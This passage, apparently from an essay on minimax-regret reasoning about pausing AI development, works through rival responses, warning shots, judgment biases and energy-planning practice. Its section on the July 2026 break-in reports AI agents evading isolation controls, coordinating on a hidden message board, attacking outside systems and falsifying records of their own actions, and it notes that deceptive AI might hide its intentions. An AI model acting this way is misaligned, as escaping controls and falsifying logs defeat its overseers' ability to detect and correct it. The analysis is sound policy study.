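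| Slow, then match the follower | 0.370 | 0.340 |

Fudenberg and Koh report the values for racing and for slowing against a follower that never slows. The 0.370 follows from their formulas. The largest regret is 0.025 for racing and 0.005 for slowing, so minimax regret favours slowing. If the leader can end its pause, it loses little when the rival doesn't pause too.

Adding one more state would again reverse the result. Suppose the follower would give up if the leader raced, but race forever if the leader slowed. Racing would then be worth about 0.472, and slowing would have a regret of 0.13. But a follower in this model has no reason to give up, because development costs nothing and the danger depends only on the leader's capability.

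The small loss from slowing also depends on seeing the rival's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay during which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard above the safety limit and the example's other values unchanged, raising that hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest delay that restraint can withstand about seven times longer. At 1.0 or above, restraint can last under any delay, because a secret lead is no longer worth the danger. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think the results might extend to the United States and China.

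### Findings that would rule out a response state

The "does the opposite" state matters most because it alone switches the verdict in the higher-risk and smaller-prize matrices back to racing. Both 2026 models exclude it, but neither includes a development cost, which is the obvious reason for a laggard to drop out. Fudenberg and Koh mention earlier models of research races in which laggards get discouraged. Evidence that a rival maintains or expands its programme as the leader spends more would count against this state. Evidence that the rival would abandon a race it could not afford, but resume if the leader stopped, would support it. Without this state, the matrices give one verdict for racing and three for pausing.

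To exclude "always builds", a government would need grounds for thinking that the rival would stop if the government stopped. An agreement with reliable inspection and penalties might provide those grounds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that large computing clusters are relatively easy to monitor, but that better algorithms may allow developers to use smaller, less visible ones. The inspection tools are also unfinished. In September 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. If both "always builds" and "does the opposite" are excluded, racing and pausing tie under the supporters' view, and pausing has the lower maximum regret in the other three matrices.

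"Copies us" would drop out of the table if the rival had committed to building regardless of what others did, or was not worried enough about a loss of control to care. If "does the opposite" stayed, racing would then win in all four matrices, including the one for better cooperation, where the largest regrets would be 2 for racing and 3 for pausing.

Both "copies us" and "does the opposite" require the rival to know what we have done. If it could not tell a real pause from a secret programme, neither state would be possible, and the first three matrices would favour racing. A government that wants others to follow its pause therefore has to make the pause visible, for instance by letting inspectors into its data centres, even though they may learn some of its secrets.

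## Warning shots as a state, and the record of 2026

A government that is unsure whether to pause might keep building and rely on a warning shot as its signal to stop. If an analyst represents this plan by adding two columns, "a warning shot occurs" and "no warning shot occurs", the columns are not act-independent, because development produces the incidents. If everyone pauses, no new model can break out of its developer's controls, so there is no way to assign a value to pausing in a world where one does. If only one country pauses, its rivals' work may still produce a warning shot, but the pause has changed how likely that is.

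As with rivals, the remedy is to define the state by whether a recognisable warning would come before a catastrophe if development continued, and whether people would then stop. Both can be true or false even if nobody builds anything, just as a bridge that no heavy lorry ever crosses may still be one that would creak before collapsing.

An ignored warning belongs in the same state as no warning, because development continues to the same catastrophe in both cases. Whether people would stop after a warning can be part of the state, even though stopping is a choice. The government is choosing now, and the later decision will fall to its successors and to companies it may not control. Promises to stop don't make that decision certain. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its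 ability to control them, but dropped the commitment in February 2026.

Whether anyone would recognise a warning depends partly on how developers work. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, calls warning shots "engineered, human creations" because somebody has to notice an incident and explain why it matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues more broadly that the risk from AI depends on how people build it. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. An analyst can allow for this by splitting the acts as well as the states, so that building with close monitoring and building without it are separate acts. The first may reveal a warning that the second would miss.

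### Building until a warning comes

The table below uses invented values and adds a third act, building until a warning comes and then stopping. Racing here means continuing to build whatever happens. In the earlier five-state example, a racing government could still stop.

| | Alignment easy | Alignment hard, heeded warning | Alignment hard, no heeded warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 |
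| Build until warned | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A government that builds until warned loses 5 points if alignment is easy, because watching for danger slows the work. If alignment is hard and people heed a warning, the government stops in time and does as well as if it had paused at the start. If alignment is hard and no warning comes, or people ignore it, the government keeps building and catastrophe follows.

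Splitting hard alignment into two states matters only because the option of building until warned has a different value in each. Racing scores 0 and pausing scores 60 in both, so if those were the only options, the two columns would be identical and there would be no reason to split them.

If the analyst merges the two states where alignment is hard and treats them as equally likely, building until warned is worth 30 in the merged state. These are the largest regrets with and without the merger.

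| States listed | Race | Build until warned | Pause | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, hard | 60 | 30 | 40 | Build until warned |
| All three | 60 | 60 | 40 | Pause |

In the merged table, the verdict depends on *w*, the chance of a heeded warning if alignment is hard. Building until warned has a regret of 60(1 − *w*) when alignment is hard, and it beats pausing if *w* is greater than one third. Since *w* is the chance that a warning comes multiplied by the chance that people heed it, 50 per cent for each gives only 25 per cent, which is too low, while 60 per cent for each gives 36 per cent, which is just enough. In the table with all three states, *w* has no effect.

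The option with the highest expected utility depends on both *w* and the probability that alignment is hard. When *w* is one half, racing is best if that probability is below 1/7, building until warned is best between 1/7 and 7/13, and pausing is best above 7/13, or about 54 per cent.

The 95 for building until warned leaves out false alarms. An incident could frighten a government into stopping even though alignment was easy. If the government then got only 60, the same as from pausing, building until warned would have a regret of 40 in that state and would tie with pausing in the merged table.

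### What a new option does to the old ones

Adding the option of building until warned leaves the regrets of racing and pausing unchanged, because it is not strictly the best option in any column. Another option could change them. Suppose a longer pause is worth 50 if alignment is easy, because the benefits arrive later, and 75 if it is hard, because researchers have more time. The table below adds this option to the merged table.

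| | Easy | Hard | Largest regret without the longer pause | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 60 | 75 |
| Build until warned | 95 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Longer pause | 50 | 75 | – | 50 |

Adding the longer pause moves the choice from building until warned to the ordinary pause, even though nobody chooses the longer one. It raises the best value available if alignment is hard from 60 to 75, which adds 15 points of regret in that column to both building until warned and the ordinary pause. But the ordinary pause's largest regret comes from the other column. This is Chernoff's objection again, since someone who wanted the ordinary pause could get it by proposing a longer one. With all three states listed, the ordinary pause wins with or without the longer one.

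### Stopping now or later

Amodei's position resembles building until warned. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Though Amodei rejects a pause, he had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

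Supporters of waiting also argue that a pause at the last safe moment would give researchers the most capable AI to study and help with their work. Some think a country or company can pause for only a few months, depending on its lead over rivals, and should save those months for when they matter most. Others fear that if a pause came early and no danger appeared, the public would turn against the next one.

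Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time, show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, the few months saved for the end would not be enough.

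Others who favour an early pause add that countries would need time to agree on inspections, and that a first pause would make a second one easier. Critics of this last claim cite the Covid pandemic, which left governments with more knowledge of emergency measures but also with organised opposition to those measures. The most troubling argument for pausing early is that an AI capable of taking over would have reason to hide its intentions until it was sure of success, so the most dangerous systems might give no warning.

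Fudenberg and Koh give another reason to doubt the value of a late pause. In their model of two firms, capabilities that already exceed the safe level keep creating risk during a pause until safety research catches up. If that takes two years and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent a year, the government has an 81 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, which reduces the value of stopping after a warning from 60 to about 49.

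In the merged table, building until warned still wins at 49, and loses to pausing only if a late stop is worth less than 40. If better models to study made a late stop worth 80, building until warned would win by a wider margin. None of these values changes the verdict with three states, because the largest regret of building until warned comes from the state with no heeded warning. To change that verdict, a supporter of waiting could argue that this state is impossible, which would reduce the largest regret of building until warned to 5, or that pausing would be worth less than 40 in that state, perhaps because a reckless rival would cause the catastrophe anyway.

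### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest candidate for a warning shot came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one meant only for internal research. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

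Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the very long records. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident.

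The break-in also happened because nobody acted in time on an earlier warning. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this behaviour was. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had built a new board. On 19 July, about seven weeks after the team first saw the behaviour, a security alert flagged unusual activity and OpenAI began stopping the tests. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

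The incident does not settle whether alignment is easy or hard. OpenAI had run the models with reduced safeguards, and later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make them over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test. Some agents also refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. But attempts to get around restrictions had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had rewarded those attempts.

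### What the companies did

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold on 26 August. It extended its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

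It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. A test result may therefore have helped trigger the pause, as a warning shot would. If so, building until warned could be safer than it looks, because a developer with good tests need not wait for an accident.

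The halt did not last long for Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far.

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), these models had internet access by mistake and did not technically escape. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

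Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that ran inside its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems. Models did exploit mistakes in the company's isolation setup, but none of these exploits compromised systems outside it.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay. A commenter added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. By Anthropic's own account, then, its longest delay was a precaution, and its incidents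 led it to improve its safeguards rather than stop.

### What employees and governments did

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed. The signers warn that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government for tools to slow the most advanced work later rather than for a slowdown now. Fudenberg and Koh cite this appeal.

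The statement is therefore meant to make a later warning easier to heed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By the first evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's had signed, according to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too soft, and said that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge's safety, somebody would close it immediately.

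The text does not mention the break-in, and its main concern predates the incident, so the timing alone cannot show that the incident produced it. The break-in did change some people's views, including thezvi's. Until then, thezvi had thought it premature to use the poor tools available to force companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought that OpenAI in particular might have to halt work in order to fix severe misalignment.

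Public officials mostly asked questions and made proposals. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, on 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its data. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that lawmakers were also stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called the models' behaviour a warning shot and urged the companies to slow down together. On the day Astra appeared, two members of Congress introduced the first bill to pause AI development, which Semafor described as largely symbolic.

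Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics say a joint slowdown could entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. If enough lawmakers come to see a slowdown as a way to protect incumbents, they may be less willing to heed the next warning.

Development slowed in places but didn't stop. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. But a delay in training one model does not show how much later its capabilities will arrive, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Nobody has measured how fast the companies would have moved without the incidents.

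### Counting the warnings

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists five earlier incidents, starting in November 2025, that its author thinks should have had the same effect. Chinese state hackers used an Anthropic model to automate most of a series of attacks. Someone used AI to steal hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government agencies. An AI model helped attackers breach a Mexican water utility, another ran a ransomware operation, and in April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment. The Chinese attacks led to a congressional hearing, but the other incidents drew little response. The author suspects that the July break-in got more attention because it made a good story and because the companies stressed its importance. By contrast, Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document.

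An analyst using the merged table might estimate *w*, the chance that a warning is heeded, from this record. If all six incidents count as warnings and a pause in some training counts as heeding one, people heeded one in six, which is below the threshold of one third, so pausing wins. But four of the six involved people misusing AI, which is weak evidence about whether developers can control it. Only the Mythos escape and the July break-in involved a model breaking out of its developer's controls on its own. If only those two count, people heeded one in two, which is above the threshold, so building until warned wins. If heeding a warning means stopping until the danger has passed, as it does in the table, people heeded none of the warnings and pausing wins.

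Even an agreed count would not give *w* directly, because one heeded warning is enough if it comes in time. If people had an independent one-in-six chance of heeding each of six warnings, they would have about a 67 per cent chance of heeding at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same few companies decide each time under the same competitive pressure, and a public that has seen several harmless incidents may become more alarmed or less.

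The record also contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. Anthropic found its three incidents after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. METR found that agents in the July incident had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. More capable systems might falsify records well enough to hide a warning. Since none of these incidents ended in catastrophe, they cannot show how often a catastrophe would come without a warning.

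The possibility of an ignored warning matters to an analyst who lists all three states, but the count does not. The events of May to July make that possibility hard to dismiss, because OpenAI restarted the tests even though its staff had seen the behaviour.

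## Experiments on how the division of events sways people

Most of the figures in a table about AI, such as the chance that people would heed a warning, are judgments. In experiments, people's judgments change with how the questioner divides up the possibilities, even when the new division adds no information. Such divisions don't affect minimax regret itself, because only a split between worlds where the acts turn out differently can change its verdict. But if an analyst fills in the table with experts' answers, the figures may depend on how the questions divided the possibilities.

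### Fault trees

Engineers use a fault tree to show how a system might fail, with a branch for each group of causes. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel supply and the ignition. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how the layout of a tree affects people's estimates of what is likely to go wrong. Adding detail made little difference. But people judged a branch to be more important when it was shown as two branches, and they were quite insensitive to what the tree left out.

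Under minimax regret, omitting a state does more harm than duplicating one, because the omission can remove the largest regret in the table. In two of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's four matrices, leaving out the state in which the rival does the opposite of what we do changes the verdict from racing to pausing. If people read tables of states as they read fault trees, an official who relied on one of those tables might never notice that a state was missing.

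### Regret or event splitting

Regret theory, which economists introduced in 1982, assumes that people compare what they get with what another choice would have brought. Unlike minimax regret, it weights these comparisons by probability. Evidence for it would still help anyone who defends minimax regret as close to how people naturally decide.

The theory allows people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose a random number from 1 to 100 determines what each of these three options pays.

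| | 1–30 | 31–60 | 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| Option B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Option C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Somebody might choose B over A and C over B, yet A over C. Regret theory explains the last choice by assuming that the gap between £18 and £4 counts for more than the gaps from £18 to £8 and from £8 to £4 combined.

A rival explanation is that a prize looks better when it appears twice, which economists call an event-splitting effect. When experimenters compared A with B, their display showed B's £8 in two columns, because A pays different amounts for 1–30 and 31–60. When they compared B with C, the display showed the £8 once, in a single column for 1–60. The effect would make B do better against A than against C, even if regret had no influence on people's choices.

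In *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) tested the two explanations separately and found that event splitting accounted for most of the apparent regret effects in earlier experiments. In *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, Humphrey (1995) reached the same conclusion, whether or not people had complete information.

Later experiments gave regret theory some support. Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, ran four experiments, found the circular choices again and concluded that event splitting did not cause them. With the payoffs above, about 12 per cent of people who saw the original display made the circular choices that regret theory predicts, compared with about 11 per cent of people who saw a display that split each prize equally often. But the two displays were shown to different groups,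 and Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, pointed out that these groups had also chosen differently on a problem that was identical for both, so one group may simply have disliked risk more.

Humphrey therefore gave every version to the same 80 people, mostly social science undergraduates. Each answered 60 problems on a computer and was paid the result of one of them in cash, £8.72 on average. Humphrey used three sets of payoffs and showed each in three displays. Across these nine cases, between 7.5 and 17.5 per cent of people made the circular choices that regret theory predicts, and at most 2.5 per cent made circular choices in the opposite direction. In two sets of payoffs, showing B's prize in the same number of pieces throughout reduced the predicted circles from 17.5 per cent to between 7.5 and 11.3 per cent, though only the fall to 7.5 was statistically significant. The third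 set showed no clear pattern. Humphrey concluded that regret theory, with some allowance for how the problems looked, fitted the results best.

One comparison changed only how the events were split. B offered a 60 per cent chance of £14 and C offered £7 for certain. When the £14 appeared in two pieces instead of one, 18 people switched from C to B and only 3 switched the other way. The two pieces are exact copies, so showing them separately does not change the regrets. With the other two sets of payoffs, about as many people switched in one direction as in the other. *Are Event-Splitting Effects Actually Boundary Effects?* (Humphrey, 2001) examines whether people like seeing more prizes or dislike seeing more zeros. The effect appeared again with the zeros held constant, but not in every case, so both motives may play a part.

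After these experiments, there is still some evidence that people choose by regret, but less than there seemed to be before 1993. The experiments also suggest that a government might choose more consistently by calculating regrets than by looking at a table and following its instincts.

### Equal shares for every category

In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might therefore answer one half to the first and one seventh to the second.

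*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) summarises the original results and reports a replication. The original experiment combined the weather question with similar ones about sport and shares. Of the 41 people who saw the first kind of wording, 19 per cent gave the equal share for the full list, such as one seventh, compared with 49 per cent of the 53 who saw the second kind.

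The replication, with 603 Americans, found smaller effects. The median estimate for Sunday was about 24 per cent with the first wording and 15 per cent with the second. The wording also mattered when people had relevant information. Participants learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants and read part of a recommendation letter for one of them. The median estimate of her chances was 70 per cent when the question suggested only that she would or would not get an offer, and 50 per cent when it drew attention to the whole group of applicants. The replication found no effect of wording on a question about which share would rise most.

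The evidence that wording changes what people do is weaker. Fox and Rottenstreich offered a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular company's share rose by more than the other 29 in a stock index. They found that 23 per cent took the bet under the first kind of wording and 11 per cent under the second. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21 and 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. However, some of Fox and Rottenstreich's participants received what they had chosen, while Ding and Feldman's did not.

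Analysts normally collect probabilities by listing a set of events and asking people for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005) studied this method in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* and found that the answers leaned towards equal probabilities. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models how people form such estimates, predicts that this bias will be strongest where people know least. Experts on superintelligence lack the years of records that weather experts can use to correct it.

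*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on the number of categories, so asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve the problem. The problem affects any table whose states are probability ranges, as in the doctor's choice of treatment, because moving both ends of the range moves the midpoint that determines the verdict.

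To see how the bias could change a decision about AI, suppose an expert privately thinks that alignment has a 30 per cent chance of being hard. Let the expert's stated answer be a mixture of 60 per cent private opinion and 40 per cent equal shares. The weights are invented, but Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, use a mixture of this kind to estimate and correct the bias in surveys. If the questionnaire lists "easy" and "hard", the answer for hard is

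0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.38.

If it lists "easy", "hard with a warning" and "hard without a warning", the two answers for hard add up to

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.45.

In the earlier five-state example, the verdict from the table that listed only the rival's choices switched from racing to pausing when this probability passed about 42 per cent. The first questionnaire would therefore lead to racing and the second to pausing, even though the table has the same two states both times and the expert has not changed their mind.

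Making hard alignment a separate state would remove that probability from the calculation, but the expert would still have to judge how well racing would go if alignment were hard. That single value covers worlds with and without a warning, so the number of outcomes the questionnaire mentions could still influence it. Using several questionnaires with different categories would at least show how much the answers depend on the categories.

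### Language models as forecasters

People increasingly ask language models for forecasts, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether the answers depend on how the questioner groups events. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share's next daily return was to fall within various ranges. One model gave 40 per cent to a small fall and 38.33 per cent to a small rise, but 81.67 per cent to the two ranges combined. Anyone able to bet at these odds could guarantee a profit. Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit, which ranged from about 0.2 per cent of the amount staked for the most consistent model to about 20 per cent for the least, although the models were about equally accurate. Adding irrelevant details to the question could make the inconsistency ten times larger.

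The best AI models give much more consistent probabilities than the rest. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven leading models how likely a claim was and, in separate conversations, how likely each possible underlying cause was and how likely the claim would be given that cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the figure implied by the separate answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger mismatches, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven did well on artificial problems that stated every number. The largest mismatches came from claims that, like most questions about AI risk, had several linked parts and only verbal evidence.

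Specialised models that return a probability for each listed answer have similar faults. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Shown a guitar and a dog, one model gave a 98 per cent probability that the guitar was to the upper left. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option 31 per cent. Across 3,427 merged options, this model gave them on average 11.5 points less than the options they contained. The shortfall was 5.4 points for the largest model in the same family. Training on correct answers did not remove the fault, but training on the same questions with the options regrouped removed much of it.

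Some models' probabilities are too high and others' are too low, so no single correction will fix them. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the commercial model Jev for separate probabilities of three labels, exactly one of which applied, and these added up to 1.14 on average rather than 1. Qwen3.8-27B leaned towards "no" and rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. An analyst who asks for the probability of "hard alignment" as a whole may therefore get a figure above or below the sum of the probabilities for its parts, depending on the model.

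### What people expect to learn afterwards

Other experiments, several of which Bonanno reviews, concern what people will find out after they choose. In 1995 Richard Larrick and Terry Boles had people play a job recruit negotiating a signing bonus. The recruits had a fallback offer, but knew only how likely its possible values were. Half would learn its actual value only if the negotiation failed, and the other half would learn it in any case. The first group were more likely than the second to accept a low bonus, since an agreement meant they would never find out that they could have done better.

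Ilana Ritov (1996) asked people to choose between two lotteries with the same average payoff, one of which was riskier and had larger prizes. People chose the riskier lottery more often when they expected to learn the results of both lotteries than when they expected to learn only the result of the one they chose. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in the same year that people tended to choose the option whose result they expected to learn whatever they chose, whether it was safe or risky. Anticipated regret could therefore make people more cautious or less. These experiments involved only two options and known probabilities, and Ritov's choices were hypothetical, so they are only indirect evidence about decisions under ignorance.

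Bonanno's model extends minimax regret to such cases. For each act, the analyst specifies which states the decision maker will still be unable to tell apart after learning the result. She feels regret only if some other act would have been at least as good in every state she still considers possible, and better in at least one. Her regret is then the largest amount she might have gained by choosing such an act.

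Humphrey's earlier model of the same experiments, from 2004, relies on probabilities and adds a second measure of people's satisfaction for outcomes that leave the state unclear. Bonanno objects that the model doesn't explain how this second measure should vary with what people learn.

Bonanno's three-act example, introduced earlier, shows the effect. The last two columns give the decision maker's largest regret, first if she will learn the state, as ordinary minimax regret assumes, and then if she will learn only how much she receives.

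| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Learns the state | Learns only the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | $10 | $10 | $2 | 20 | 5 |
| Second act | $1 | $30 | $1 | 9 | 9 |
| Third act | $4 | $18 | $7 | 12 | 12 |

If she chooses the first act and receives $10, the state could be 1 or 2. The first act is the best choice in state 1, so she can't be sure another act would have paid more, and the regret of 20 disappears. If she receives $2, she knows the state is 3 and that the third act would have paid $5 more. If she chooses the second act and receives $1, the state is 1 or 3. Both other acts would have paid more in either state, and the most she could have missed is $9. The third act pays a different amount in every state, so the payment reveals the state. The choice therefore moves from the second act to the first when she will learn only her payment.

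The list of states is the same in both cases, but the states group together differently afterwards, and this grouping can differ between acts. An analyst who adopts Bonanno's rule therefore has to justify both a list of states and a forecast of what people will learn from each act.

### A pause that reveals nothing

In an earlier example without rivals, racing was worth 100 if alignment was easy and 0 if it was hard, and pausing was worth 60 either way, so the largest regrets were 60 for racing and 40 for pausing. In Bonanno's model, a government that paused and received 60 would not know whether alignment had been easy, so it could not say that racing would have been better. Pausing therefore has no regret. Racing keeps its regret of 60, because a government that raced would learn from the result whether alignment was easy or hard.

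The value of the pause hardly affects the verdict of Bonanno's rule. If a pause were worth only 1, ordinary minimax regret would strongly favour racing, whose largest regret would be 1, compared with 99 for pausing. Bonanno's rule would still favour pausing, which would carry no regret, while racing would carry a regret of 1. The government would give up almost everything it could gain from AI because nobody would ever find out what racing would have brought.

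If racing ended in human extinction, nobody would be left to feel regret. Regret in the literal sense of a feeling would then be zero for both acts, and a rule based on it would treat the worst possible outcome as harmless.

A government that pauses can escape regret in Bonanno's sense if everyone stops, but not if a rival goes ahead and succeeds, because the rival's success reveals what racing would have brought. In the four-state table at the start, a government that paused would get 20 only if its rivals built AI and alignment was easy. From that result it would know that racing would have brought 100, so its regret would be 80. Racing would still have a regret of 100, so the verdict is the same as with ordinary minimax regret.

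The rule could also discourage research. In the example without rivals, suppose scientists use the pause to find out how hard alignment is, but the result comes too late to change the pause's value of 60. The pause has a regret of 40 if they discover that alignment was easy, but none if nobody does the research. A government that wanted to minimise felt regret would therefore prefer to pause without doing the research, even if the research cost nothing.

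Felt regret may explain how officials behave, since voters can blame them only for mistakes that come to light, but it is a poor standard for judging a public decision. If a pause delays a cure that safe AI would have produced, patients suffer whether or not anyone learns that the AI would have been safe. Savage's "loss" includes that harm because it depends only on the outcomes. Distress and mistrust after a visible mistake are also real harms, but an analyst can include them in the values of the outcomes and weigh them against the lives and income at stake.

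## The record of regret analysis in energy and climate planning

Planners in Great Britain have used minimax regret for years to decide which power lines to strengthen and how much generating capacity to secure. They call the method least worst regret. The states in their analyses are scenarios that describe in detail how energy supply and demand might develop.

When power lines cannot carry all the electricity that generators want to send, the system operator pays some generators to produce less and others elsewhere to produce more. Stronger lines reduce these payments, but they take years to build and may turn out to be unnecessary. The National Energy System Operator (NESO)'s *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, written around 2017, explains how the operator weighed the risk of high payments against the risk of building unnecessary lines. National Grid ran the system at the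 time, and NESO has since taken over.

The review illustrates the rule by comparing four strategies across the four scenarios then in use. The scenarios differ in prosperity and in how hard the country tries to cut carbon emissions. The first four columns give net present values (benefits minus costs, with later years counting for less).

| | Gone Green | Consumer Power | Slow Progression | No Progression | Largest regret |
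|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 17 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Strategy 2 | 18 | 27 | 30 | 13 | 7 |
| Strategy 3 | 15 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 5 |
| Strategy 4 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 17 |

The rule selects strategy 3, which also has the highest average value. Without No Progression, strategies 2 and 3 would tie.

The operator decided one year at a time. It worked out the best set of lines for each scenario. If at least one scenario required a line by the earliest possible date, the operator compared the regret of going ahead with the regret of waiting. It assumed that within a year it would know roughly which scenario was coming true, so a needless start could waste at most one year's spending. The operator therefore started projects readily, because design work is cheap, but hesitated over the last years of construction, which can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. At that stage, a single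 scenario with no use for the line could be enough to justify waiting.

### The dispute over Gone Green

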